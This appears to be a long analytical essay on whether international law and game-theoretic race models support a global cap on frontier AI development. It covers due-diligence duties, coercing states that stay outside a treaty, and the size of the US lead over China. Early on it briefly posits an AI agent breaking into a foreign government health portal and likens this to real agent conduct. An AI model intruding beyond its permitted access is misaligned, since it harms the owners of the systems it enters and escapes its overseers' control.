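International law has never fully accepted the sovereignty objection's assumption that what a country builds at home is its own business. In the early twentieth century, fumes from a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in the American state of Washington. The two governments agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. The tribunal held Canada responsible even though a private company owned the smelter, and it limited the smelter's future emissions.

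Lawyers have since extended this principle well beyond fumes. Suppose that, during a test, an American company's AI agent broke into a government health-insurance portal in Australia. OpenAI's agents did something similar to Hugging Face. Australia could argue that the United States had let a company use its territory to harm another country. It would have to show that the harm was significant, which might be difficult if the agent had only looked at a few records. The kind of harm would also be a problem, because the United Nations' International Law Commission, which drafts rules for states to consider, limited its articles on prevention to harm that activities cause "through their physical consequences". That clearly covers a smelter's fumes but may not cover a data breach.

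Australia would then have to show that the American government had been careless. As Plakokefalos (2013) explains, international courts treat the duty to prevent harm as a duty of due diligence, so a state that took reasonable precautions has not broken it even if harm occurs. What counts as reasonable "remains elusive". The United States could point to company audits and safety tests, and Australia could answer that the agent escaped despite them.

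Loss of control over a superintelligence is a harder case because it has not happened yet, whereas the Trail tribunal could examine damaged fields. But lawyers now understand the duty to apply when a state plans a hazardous activity, before anyone is hurt. The commission's final articles, from 2001, explicitly include a low probability of disastrous harm. A training run with even a small chance of killing people abroad would seem to fit that description, and its consequences would clearly be physical. That chance would be hard to prove, however. Governments can estimate how often dams fail from the record of other dams, but they have no such record for superintelligence.

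Even if the duty applies, it doesn't require a state to accept a cap. Brunnée's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* notes that lawyers distinguish substantive duties, such as preventing serious harm, from procedural ones. The procedural duties in the commission's articles include assessing the risk, warning the states it may affect and consulting them. For AI, these duties might require the United States to tell other governments about an unusually dangerous training run and listen to their objections, but it could still go ahead if it took enough care.

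States have usually written separate rules for dangers that threaten everyone at once. The Institut de Droit International (2023), a body of international lawyers, points out that the commission's articles leave out harm to areas that belong to no state, such as the high seas. The commission dealt with ozone depletion and climate change in other guidelines, and governments set limits on ozone-depleting chemicals by treaty. The duty not to harm others is a good answer to the claim that sovereignty includes a right to endanger foreigners, and it gives other countries grounds to demand care and information. But they would still need a treaty to cap AI development.

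### States that refuse

Consent cannot justify imposing limits on a state that never signs. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for such a state without its agreement. But supporters of a global cap can't leave these states alone, because a single reckless project in one of them could defeat the treaty's purpose.

Scher and colleagues would allow only parties to own or make AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. The draft treaty that accompanies If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies contains the same rule and gives its purpose as "the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Scher and colleagues would also authorise "Protective Actions" if there were credible evidence that any state, party or not, was developing superintelligence or about to start. These could include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes.

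The MIRI Technical Governance Team defends this approach in a post on the forum LessWrong. The team hopes to persuade most countries to join by offering them access to the coalition's computing clusters, technical help and monitoring costs scaled to their income. The coalition would then make staying out less attractive, and researchers who moved to an outside country to do forbidden work would risk arrest. The team argues that outsiders could cause many fewer problems without advanced chips, which very few firms can make. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, an outsider could hardly produce its own chips, and those it already had would gradually wear out.

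Refusing to sell chips does little damage to legal sovereignty, since no country has a right to buy another's products. The United States already restricts chip sales to China without Chinese consent. The refusal does reduce a country's AI sovereignty, which is what many outsiders care about most. (The next section but one considers trade penalties.)

Military action is much harder to justify. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and argue that AI threats may require action in advance. Article 51 refers to a state that suffers an armed attack, and some governments also accept self-defence against an imminent one. But a training run is not an attack, and nobody can say when a run would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues would reply that by the time the danger was obvious, it might be too late to stop it. However, a government could use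 that argument to justify bombing almost any rival's laboratory.

They include several safeguards for that reason. Except in emergencies, governments would have to try sanctions and diplomacy first. They would have to limit harm to civilians and publish their reasons and the conditions for stopping, and they could not occupy territory permanently or try to change the regime. The council would review each action afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The parties would promise not to retaliate against each other's protective actions, but a country outside the treaty that came under attack would have made no such promise.

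The precedents for imposing limits on states that never accepted them are weaker than they look. The MIRI team cites sanctions on North Korea and sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many states regard North Korea as still bound by it, so in both cases other governments could say they were enforcing a promise. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, are more like the states that would refuse an AI treaty, and all three have kept their nuclear weapons. The AI treaty drafters know this and conclude that an AI agreement must be stricter, because they think one superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

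The best defence of coercion rests on the duty not to harm others rather than on consent. A country whose project might kill people everywhere is also imposing a risk on states that never agreed to it. If the danger were as great and as well established as Scher and colleagues believe, few people would think sovereignty protected the project. But a country outside the treaty might sincerely estimate the risk at one in ten thousand, as some experts do. It would then face attack by two governments that had built the most powerful models themselves before forbidding others to do the same.

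Taiwan's membership could be complicated. It makes most of the world's AI chips, so the agreement would have to include it, but China does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues would copy Taiwan's existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and allows IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

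### Unequal burdens

Fewer states would refuse a treaty that required less of them. Stauffacher's proposal for the ICT4Peace Foundation therefore divides AI governance into three layers. Binding rules would apply only to extreme risks from the largest systems. Below that, governments and companies would cooperate voluntarily on technical matters, such as shared tests, a common format for reporting incidents and recognition of each other's safety assessments. Each state would still decide everything else, including how people may use AI, what content it may produce, where data must be stored and which industries to support.

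Stauffacher also separates three things that governments mean by sovereign AI: controlling their own data centres, training frontier models at home and making their own rules. The binding layer would restrict only the second, and only above 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. He argues that agreeing to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country's development does not meaningfully constrain any country's. This is convincing for Kenya or Peru, which have no prospect of training such a model soon, but much less so for the United States and China, which would bear nearly all of the burden. The proposal therefore reverses the inequality that poorer countries fear, but its success depends on the two states that would lose most from it.

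The high threshold also reduces safety somewhat. Because the binding rules also depend on what a system can do, they don't restrict large but harmless models. But a developer can't demonstrate a model's capabilities before at least partly training it, which might be too late to prevent a loss of control. Scher and colleagues' lower cap avoids this problem by forbidding the training run in advance, but it restricts many more countries and many harmless models.

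Stauffacher would give poorer countries something in return. Development banks would pay for open models that anyone can use, and neighbouring countries would share computing centres, as European physicists share the laboratory CERN. He also wants funding for officials from these countries to take part in the negotiations. This would make their consent more meaningful, because a government that can't afford AI experts may sign a text it had no real part in writing.

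Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect an even looser arrangement. They predict overlapping institutions with different members, some making binding rules and others voluntary ones, because they think treaties will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Governments would find this easier to accept, since each could join the bodies it liked. But Klein and Patrick warn that a dissatisfied country could move to a rival body or create one. That may be tolerable for standards and research, but a cap would fail if the United States or China moved.

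### The American rejection of the health regulations

The United States recently rejected, on sovereignty grounds, an agreement that asked for far less than a cap on AI would. The International Health Regulations are binding rules on how countries prepare for and report disease outbreaks. In 2024 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted amendments by consensus, including a new "pandemic emergency" category for the most serious threats, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). The United States formally rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. Italy also rejected them, according to 9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to international health regulations*.

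The US health department (HHS) claimed in its press release *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) that the amendments would let the WHO "order global lockdowns, travel restrictions, or any other measures it sees fit". Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the changes risked "unwarranted interference with our national sovereign right to make health policy", as quoted in The Standard's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms*.

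The claim about lockdowns was wrong, because the regulations define the WHO's emergency recommendations as non-binding advice. Four days before the American rejection, the British health minister Ashley Dalton told Parliament that nobody had proposed, at any stage of the negotiations, to let the WHO impose lockdowns, vaccinations or border restrictions on Britain (Dalton, 2025, *International Health Regulations amendments*).

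The American government had a better argument about procedure. Amendments to the regulations bind every country that doesn't reject them in time, and a legislature could easily miss the deadline or never hold a vote. According to the health department, the amendments would have bound the United States even though it was leaving the WHO. But the procedure also let the United States refuse them without anyone's permission, which Scher and colleagues' draft would not allow countries outside the council to do.

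Careful drafting may therefore not satisfy governments that distrust international bodies, since the amendments left lockdowns to each country and the United States rejected them anyway. A cap on AI would be harder to defend. The US health department was wrong to claim that the WHO would be able to give orders, but Scher and colleagues' council could, with American agreement, change what American companies may train, and foreign inspectors could stop individual training runs. An American refusal would also do more damage. Other countries can share warnings about a new virus without the United States, but a cap on frontier AI would achieve little if the country with the leading models stayed out.

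## Whether racing serves a state's own interest

Many opponents of limits on AI think no government would want to keep one, even one it had freely signed, because a state gains by racing whether or not its rival holds back. If they are right, a promise to stop is worth little unless someone can punish a state that breaks it. Whether they are right depends mostly on how much governments want to win and how much they fear a catastrophe. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when racing would serve a state's interest, but not how strong those two motives are in a real government.

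### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research institute. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes the usual version, in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both stayed silent than if both betrayed.

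An arms race can work the same way. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, gives an example in which nuclear weapons cost 1 point to build and a country that has them can take 2 points from a rival that doesn't. Each number below is the payoff of the country that chooses the row.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −2 |
| Build | 1 | −1 |

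Building earns a country 1 point more than holding back, whatever its rival does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −1 instead of −2 if the rival builds. Both countries therefore build and end up with −1, though both would have had 0 if neither had built. A treaty alone doesn't help, because each country would gain by breaking it even if it were certain that the other would comply. The treaty would need a penalty of more than 1 point for building.

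The trust game, also called the stag hunt, has different payoffs. These numbers come from Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*. (Their own table matches their text only if the row player's payoff is the second number in each pair.)

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

A state should race if it expects its rival to race, since 1 is better than 0, and hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, since 10 is better than 2. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, in which neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone: both hold back, or both race. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it should race however likely its rival is to hold back.

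A mutual limit can therefore last without penalties in a trust game, as long as each side has enough assurance that the other will keep to it. Which game the two states are in depends on whether a state that knew its rival had stopped would rather stop too or carry on alone.

### A model of a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model to find out when a state would rather stop. Two states each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. Five quantities describe their situation:

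- The safety level *s* is the chance that the winner keeps control of its system. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.
- The capability gap Δ is the size of the leader's head start.
- The uncertainty σ determines how much luck affects who wins.
- The winner's advantage *W* runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
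- *C* is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does. If the winner loses control, both get −*C*. A state's expected payoff is therefore:

(chance of winning) × [own *s* − (1 − own *s*) × *C*] + (chance of losing) × [rival's *s* × (1 − *W*) − (1 − rival's *s*) × *C*]

When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Safety work takes time, so a state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of a head start of 1 − *s*, or 0.15.

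Comparing the payoffs of pausing and racing gives four thresholds for *C*, two for each state. In the table, *B* stands for (1 − *s*)/σ.

| | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | *C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1 | *C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1 |
| Laggard | *C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1 | *C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1 |

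Each formula multiplies by the state's own chance of losing, so the likelier a state is to lose, the more it has to fear a catastrophe before it will pause. Roussel and colleagues name four possible outcomes:

- In **Safe Harmony**, both states pause, and this is the only stable outcome.
- In **Trust**, both pausing and both racing are stable, as in the trust game.
- In **Subversion**, the leader pauses and the laggard races.
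- In **Preemption**, both race, and this is the only stable outcome. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.

### Two equal rivals

Suppose that σ = 0.1 and *W* = 1, so luck matters fairly little and the loser gets nothing. If the states are level, each has a 50% chance of winning when they make the same choice. A state that races while the other pauses has an 82% chance. Its payoffs then depend on *C*:

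| Own choice and rival's choice | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, rival pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Pause, rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Race, rival races | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

At *C* = 1 the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. At *C* = 3 they are in a trust game, in which each does better by pausing if the other also pauses. At *C* = 10 each should pause even if the other races. According to the formulas, the first change happens at about *C* = 1.59 and the second at about *C* = 8.86.

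The thresholds fall to about 0.29 and 3.93 if the winner's advantage is smaller, with *W* = 0.5, so that a safe loss is worth half as much as a win. Two governments that didn't expect the winner to dominate the loser could therefore keep a joint pause even if they feared a catastrophe much less.

Greater fear also means the two sides need less trust in each other. With *W* = 1, a state at *C* = 2 should pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will too. At *C* = 3 it needs to be 48% confident, and at *C* = 6 only 13%. Katzke and Futerman use the same relationship to argue that checks on a treaty could work even if they were far from perfect. A later section considers how good the checks could be.

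Even if the catastrophe is human extinction, *C* may be below 1.59. When *W* = 1, the zero on this scale is total defeat by the rival, so *C* measures how much worse extinction is than defeat, relative to how much better victory is than defeat. Someone who thinks life under Chinese domination would be about as bad as extinction has a *C* close to 0 and should race. Vance's warning about people "enslaved" by Chinese-controlled AI therefore supports racing more strongly than any forecast of lost profits does.

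### A leader and a laggard

If one state has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a racing laggard would gain on a pausing leader, then with σ = 0.1 and *W* = 1 it wins 88% of the time when both make the same choice. The leader would take part in a joint pause at any *C*, because it would probably win anyway, and it would pause even if the laggard raced when *C* is above about 1.35. The laggard would join a pause only when *C* is above about 3.56.

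At *C* = 3, the leader therefore pauses and the laggard races. By racing, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.15. The leader would like the laggard to stop, but racing in response would lower the leader's own payoff from 0.45 to 0.30. The chance of a catastrophe is just under 6%, all of it from the laggard.

This is close to what American opponents of limits fear, with China as the laggard. More trust would not solve the problem, because the laggard races even when it is certain that the leader will pause. The formulas imply that, with these values, the trust game disappears once the lead exceeds about 0.13. Beyond that point, any *C* high enough to persuade the laggard to pause is also high enough that the leader will pause whatever the laggard does. The outcome then depends on how much the laggard fears a catastrophe. Amodei's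 plan to widen the American lead with tighter chip controls would therefore make Washington more willing to pause and Beijing less willing. But the laggard's threshold never exceeds about 4.18, so if *C* is higher than that, a joint pause is stable however large the lead.

The leader can also make pausing more attractive to the laggard. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such sharing would lower *W* in Roussel and colleagues' model. At *C* = 3 and a lead of 0.2, the laggard would join once *W* fell to about 0.88, where losing safely is worth only 12% as much as winning. The laggard would still have to believe that the leader would keep sharing after it had won, when nobody could force it to.

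The level of hostility between the rivals also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) summarises related work in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A big American lead might therefore be safe when relations are good but dangerous during a crisis.

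### What happens after a pause

In Roussel and colleagues' model, one of the two states still wins the race to superintelligence under a joint pause, and does so without risk. Such a pause resembles careful development more than a moratorium, under which nobody would have superintelligence until the parties lifted the ban.

The thresholds rise if a pause means stopping. Suppose the loser gets nothing and today's world is worth 0.5, halfway between victory and defeat. A state that raced while its rival had stopped would be sure to finish first, so it would get 0.85 − 0.15*C* from racing and 0.5 from stopping. It would stop only if *C* exceeded about 2.33, compared with 1.59 in the original model. With no competitor, it would also have less reason to hurry. If it took more care and cut the risk from 15% to 10%, it would stop only if *C* exceeded 4. A state cheating in secret might be unable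 to take that extra care, since it would want to finish before anyone noticed.

The LessWrong post also treats a joint pause as a complete halt, after which nothing changes. A state that races alone then either wins or causes "doom", the post's word for losing control. If doom is *d* times as bad as winning is good, both measured from today's world, stopping is better than racing alone when the chance of doom exceeds 1/(1 + *d*). Above that threshold, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game. The threshold is 10% if doom is 9 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

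The post replies to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who thinks the chance of doom would have to be "well north of 50%" before states could agree to stop. Ash points out that a country can build nuclear weapons and never use them, so it can always retaliate, but a country that gives up superintelligence has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly builds one that obeys the rival. The post answers that this threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, because a state whose rival has stopped is in no danger of losing.

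That is correct, but Ash's worry applies again when a state can't be sure that its rival has stopped. Suppose the chance of doom is 20%, and doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should pause once it is 44% confident that its rival will. If losing is twice as bad, it needs to be 55% confident. When the two sides fear defeat more, they are still in a trust game, but the agreement is harder to reach.

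If the gain from winning outweighs the harm from losing and the chance of doom is very low, both states may even prefer a race to a joint halt, which the post calls "deadlock". Neither would then want a treaty, however good its checks were.

### The model's other assumptions

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers, including the AI Impacts survey discussed earlier, but those researchers were not comparing a race with a pause. The model also assumes that pausing removes the risk completely, which no survey supports.

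Raising the assumed risk of racing makes a joint pause easier to keep, but it also makes a state much less willing to pause alone. With two equal rivals and the other values unchanged, the thresholds are about 2.93 and 5.16 if racing carries a 5% risk, and about 0.58 and 21.3 if it carries a 30% risk. This happens because the same number sets both the danger of racing and the speed it brings. A rival that takes twice the risk also gains twice the head start, so a state that holds back is almost certain to lose. In reality, cutting a safety test might add a lot of danger and save very little time.

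In the model, the uncertainty σ measures how far luck can make up for a lack of capability, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always builds it. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for equal rivals to about 0.76 and 2.16, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chances. Doubts about whether superintelligence can be built at all might also discourage racing, but the model doesn't show this.

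The model also gives both states the same value of *C*, but governments clearly don't agree on it. Suppose two equal rivals keep the original values, except that *C* is 1 for the United States and 5 for China. The United States races whatever China does. China would have joined a pause, but it would need a *C* above 8.86 to pause alone, so it races too. One sceptical government can therefore start a race that the other doesn't want. Kratsios and Trump both play down the danger, which makes this a realistic problem for any agreement now.

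The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Readers can check that the thresholds follow from the payoff function, so the authors' sympathies could affect only the choice of assumptions. Some choices favour a moratorium, above all the assumption that a pause ends in a safe win. Others make a moratorium look harder. In Roussel and colleagues' model, for example, states can't change their minds as they learn more or choose something between racing and pausing.

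### Why other models disagree

Other models reach different conclusions mostly because they value a catastrophe differently, or because they differ on whether one state's restraint makes everyone safer.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model in which teams trade safety for speed. A disaster is worth 0, a successful project is worth 1, and a team whose rival succeeds gets 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. Enmity is capped at 1, so losing is never worse than a disaster, but for bitter enemies it is just as bad. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, *C* is always 0. Bitter enemies therefore have a strong reason to cut corners. The model does not show that a race would continue if catastrophe were worse than defeat, because it leaves that case out.

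They did find that extra competitors and extra knowledge can be dangerous. One example is a race between two bitter enemies in which capability matters twice as much as the most a team can gain by dropping all precautions. If nobody knows how capable anyone is, both teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows everyone's. With five teams and no knowledge of capabilities, it is 60%. More teams don't always increase the danger, because when teams know only their own capabilities, adding competitors can make a weak team less likely to win by taking risks.

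The result about knowledge matters for treaties because inspections would show each side how far the other had progressed. It depends partly on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption, using the same kind of formula for the chance of winning as Roussel and colleagues. In their model, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close abandon safety to get ahead. If luck plays a substantial part, the first effect outweighs the second, and the race is safer when all states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. If even a small lead nearly guarantees victory, openness makes the race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would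 fail to build one.

Katzke and Futerman argue, without a formal model, that the race is a trust game. They accept two assumptions that people who favour racing usually make: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and understand this. They argue that a race would then greatly raise the risk of an attack by a rival, a loss of control, or a seizure of power by whoever runs the system, so each state would rather hold back if it believed the other would.

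The dangers Katzke and Futerman describe show that two states would be better off if neither raced. That is also true in a prisoner's dilemma, so it doesn't settle which game the states are in. Their argument also requires racing alone to be worse for a state than stopping together. Some of the dangers remain for a state that races alone, including a coup by the people who control the system, but others shrink because a state without a competitor can take more time over safety. Their conclusion is convincing to someone who thinks superintelligence would be very hard to control even with plenty of time, but much less so to someone who thinks the danger comes mainly from haste.

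They also give an example of a frightened state that races anyway. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control of its own. Under these assumptions it should build, even at the risk of human extinction. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would reverse the decision without changing anyone's view of the danger.

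In Abraham and colleagues' model, each country develops AGI at either a normal or an accelerated pace, and neither can stop. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, each country loses *c*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and in a trust game if it is less than *c*. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.2, then (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is 1.8, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1 and in a trust game if *c* is 3.

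In Abraham and colleagues' model, a joint race is always stable, however great the shared harm. Once one country accelerates, both suffer the full harm, so the other gains nothing by being careful. This is why Abraham and colleagues place so much weight on ways for countries to assure each other. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the careful state might still win and build its system safely, so a state will pause alone if it is frightened enough.

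Commercial rewards can make restraint harder still. Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which countries profit from AI before AGI arrives. With the numbers above, a fixed pace for each country and a 10% chance each round that AGI arrives, joint restraint is stable without those profits only when the shared cost exceeds 1.8. If a country that accelerates alone earns an extra 0.5 points a round, the shared cost must exceed 6.3. Restraint gets easier if countries can respond to cheating by accelerating permanently, though this threat works only if they can detect the cheating. Restraint can then last when AGI is probably a long way off and both countries earn more from joint restraint than from a joint race.

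*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, is more pessimistic about repeated play. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Repeated rounds, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike all increase the pressure to compete. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

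### Whose interest counts

All these results depend on what governments believe, and Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more afraid. They cite a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, signed by more than 30,000 people, the Bletchley Declaration, signed by 28 countries, and the AI safety institutes that several governments later set up. But most of this happened in 2023 and 2024, before the second Trump administration turned against global AI governance. Signing a declaration is also a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a lead. And growing alarm may show that people think a catastrophe is more likely, not that it would be worse, which in the model would change the risk of racing rather than *C*.

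A government may also act against its country's interest. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single rational actor, though they acknowledge that American parties compete for the presidency every four years. A president who races can point to a growing economy and a lead over China before the next election, while a catastrophe might come only after he leaves office. He could reasonably conclude that racing served him well even if, under the same model, it was bad for the United States.

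## How much a complying state would lose

The United States would have the most to lose from a limit, because its companies build the best models. On most broad tests, Chinese companies are six to eight months behind. How much the United States would lose by giving up some of that lead depends on whether China accepts the same limit, how much a few months' lead matters, and what people could still do with the AI they already have.

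### The lead in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares American and Chinese models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day, it measures the gap as the time since an American model first beat the best Chinese score as of that day. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

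The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation got a similar result more recently. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind. CAISI picked its tests before seeing the results and included some unpublished ones, which developers can't prepare for. DeepSeek's model scored 96% on one published mathematics contest, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99%, but only 44% on an unpublished programming test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

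Two smaller figures often appear in this debate, but neither measures the gap between the countries. The first is from another Epoch AI analysis, which found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. That gap is related to the one between the countries because most leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. But some American companies release open models, and some Chinese companies keep models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max closed. The index also leaves out unreleased models, which may make the American lead look smaller than it is.

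The four-month figure also depends on a lenient test for catching up. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it had at least a 5% chance of being as good as the closed one. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The average difference was eight points on the index. Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that the best score rises by 14 points a year, so eight points is about seven months of progress.

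The second figure comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and covers only hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results.

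A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In April 2026, two American models brought some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then compared Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, with the leading American ones. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the American models completed 28.5. In 41 tests of breaking into browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so in about 20. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% overall on the same tests and the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

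Some analysts think the US lead has almost disappeared. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had fallen from 9% in May to 3% in October. The 3% is the difference between DeepSeek's score of 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4 on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. It doesn't directly measure how many months behind DeepSeek is, and CAISI found that two models can score almost the same on one set of tests while one is far better at harder work. In late November, however, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the possibility that export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

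The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. An American model, Gemini 3 Pro, had first passed that level five months earlier. By 28 May no Chinese model in the index had done better, so the gap had grown to more than six months. A government that planned a pause around a precise estimate of the gap could easily be wrong by two months.

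### Computing power

The American lead in computing power is much larger. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a May 2025 estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. A widely quoted split is 75% of the world's AI computing power for the United States, 15% for China and about 5% for the European Union, which would make the American advantage only fivefold. The American and Chinese shares match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 catalogue of about 500 large clusters by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues. They estimated that it covered only 10% to 20% of the world total, so undisclosed clusters could change the split considerably. Such counts also go by where chips are located, so China's share leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

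Chinese developers have taken seven or eight months to match American models, less time than a tenfold American advantage in chips would suggest. If algorithms kept improving on the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, a country with a tenth of the chips could match the leader's largest training run about two years later. The actual lag is probably shorter in part because Chinese developers can copy methods that already work. American companies may also use much of their extra computing power to serve customers rather than to train models.

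At the end of a pause, computing power would matter more than the gap between models. If the United States and China both kept their chips, the United States could start many more large training runs on the day the limit ended. American negotiators who looked only at the gap between models would underestimate how much of their country's advantage would survive.

### Whether a lead brings dominance

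Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage". But the American lead is currently about eight points on Epoch AI's index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Companies will pay for that difference, and it could matter a great deal in hacking, but it would not let one country rule another.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that more advanced AI would automatically change this. If AI improves in many small steps, a state with AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one only slightly behind. Military power also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and even with better software, a state can't build them quickly while robots remain limited. Dominance would therefore require a large lead, and rivals have several ways to prevent one.

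The easiest way for a rival to close the gap is to copy the leader. Developers who are behind can learn from the leader's published methods and train on its models' answers. They could also steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means a company can keep out the best-resourced states. They think reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months. If copying failed, a rival could resort to sabotage.

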